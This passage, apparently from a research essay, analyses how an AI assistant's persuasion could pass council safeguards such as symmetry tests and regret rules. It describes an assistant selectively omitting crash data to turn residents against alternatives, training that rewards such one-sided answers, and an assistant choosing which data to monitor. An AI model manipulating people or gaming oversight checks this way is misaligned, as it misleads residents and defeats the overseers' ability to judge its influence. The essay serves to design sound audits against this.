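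The last target is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, the system looks for one that can't be made better under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. The system doesn't have to decide which Bob is right, but because the two Bobs disagree completely, it can't show him anything.

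Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable if the same numbers are given a different story, such as one with piano lessons in place of the conspiracy theories and, in place of Bob, a child who hates the lessons at first. So knowing what each version of a person would accept isn't always enough to tell good influence from bad. Howard and Harman had to look beyond predicted gladness for the same reason.

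### How a system could pass the symmetry test

An assistant that can make residents like the closure can also make them dislike a widening. Its recommendations could therefore pass a symmetry test that the council required as a safeguard, in which residents must accept the closure and also say that they would not have accepted a widening.

Suppose that without the assistant, 70% of residents would accept the closure once it was in place, and 70% would accept the widening if that were done instead. By the Fréchet bounds, at least 40% would then accept whichever plan they got. After the closure, the assistant mentions crashes on wide roads to everyone who asks, but leaves out crashes on the side streets that now carry the diverted traffic. A year later, 70% accept the closure, but only 35% say they would have accepted a widening. The survey implies that at most 35% would accept whichever plan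 they got. This appears to refute the critic, although the streets are no better or worse than before.

The same tactic would satisfy Howard's rule, which requires that a person is glad of the decision and would have regretted the opposite one. The tactic would fail this test only if someone could show that the predicted regret was unreasonable. If developers rewarded the assistant for the gap between the two figures, it could earn the reward by turning people against alternatives. Training would reinforce one-sided answers if they widened the gap, even if nobody intended this.

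The council could instead check whether residents reject bad plans, but an overall average can mislead here too. Suppose there are 90 minor bad plans and 10 major ones. Residents accept only 18 of the minor plans, but the assistant gets them to accept all 10 major ones. Overall they accept 28% of bad plans, which looks like good judgement, even though w is 100% for the plans that matter most. An auditor would have to check the major plans separately.

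### Withholding the influence

The most direct remedy is to keep the assistant away from some of the people who judge the plans. Researchers could randomly assign similar towns to a closure or a widening, and then randomly choose half of each group in which the assistant never discusses street plans. If it were behaving as in the last example, acceptance after a year might look like this:

| Plan | Assistant discusses it | Assistant doesn't |
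|---|---|---|
| Closure | 70% | 70% |
| Widening | 35% | 70% |

Acceptance is equal in the right-hand column, so the assistant produced the whole gap in the other column. In practice, an assistant that recommended the closure might also praise it, so both rows could change.

Small effects would be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point change from 70% acceptance, researchers would need about 3,700 people in each group, and more if they assigned whole towns instead of individuals. But assigning individuals would also be a problem, because people who used the assistant would talk to neighbours who didn't.

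It may also be hard to find towns that AI hasn't influenced. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, including about politics, and AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Silencing one assistant won't help much if residents ask another with the same slant. Researchers could record opinions before introducing the assistant, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, but those opinions might already reflect earlier conversations with AI.

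Withholding the assistant also can't show whether its influence was good. If acceptance is ten points higher where residents talked to it, the assistant may have misled them or taught them something true. To find out, the council needs evidence about the plans themselves, such as injuries, ambulance times and shop takings. With enough towns, researchers could use this evidence to sort the plans into better and worse, then compare b and w with and without the assistant. If the assistant raised b and lowered w, as accurate leaflets might, its influence would make acceptance better evidence.

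Someone other than the assistant and its developer has to collect those figures and decide in advance what to count. If the assistant chose which junctions to monitor, it could make a bad plan look good without persuading any residents.
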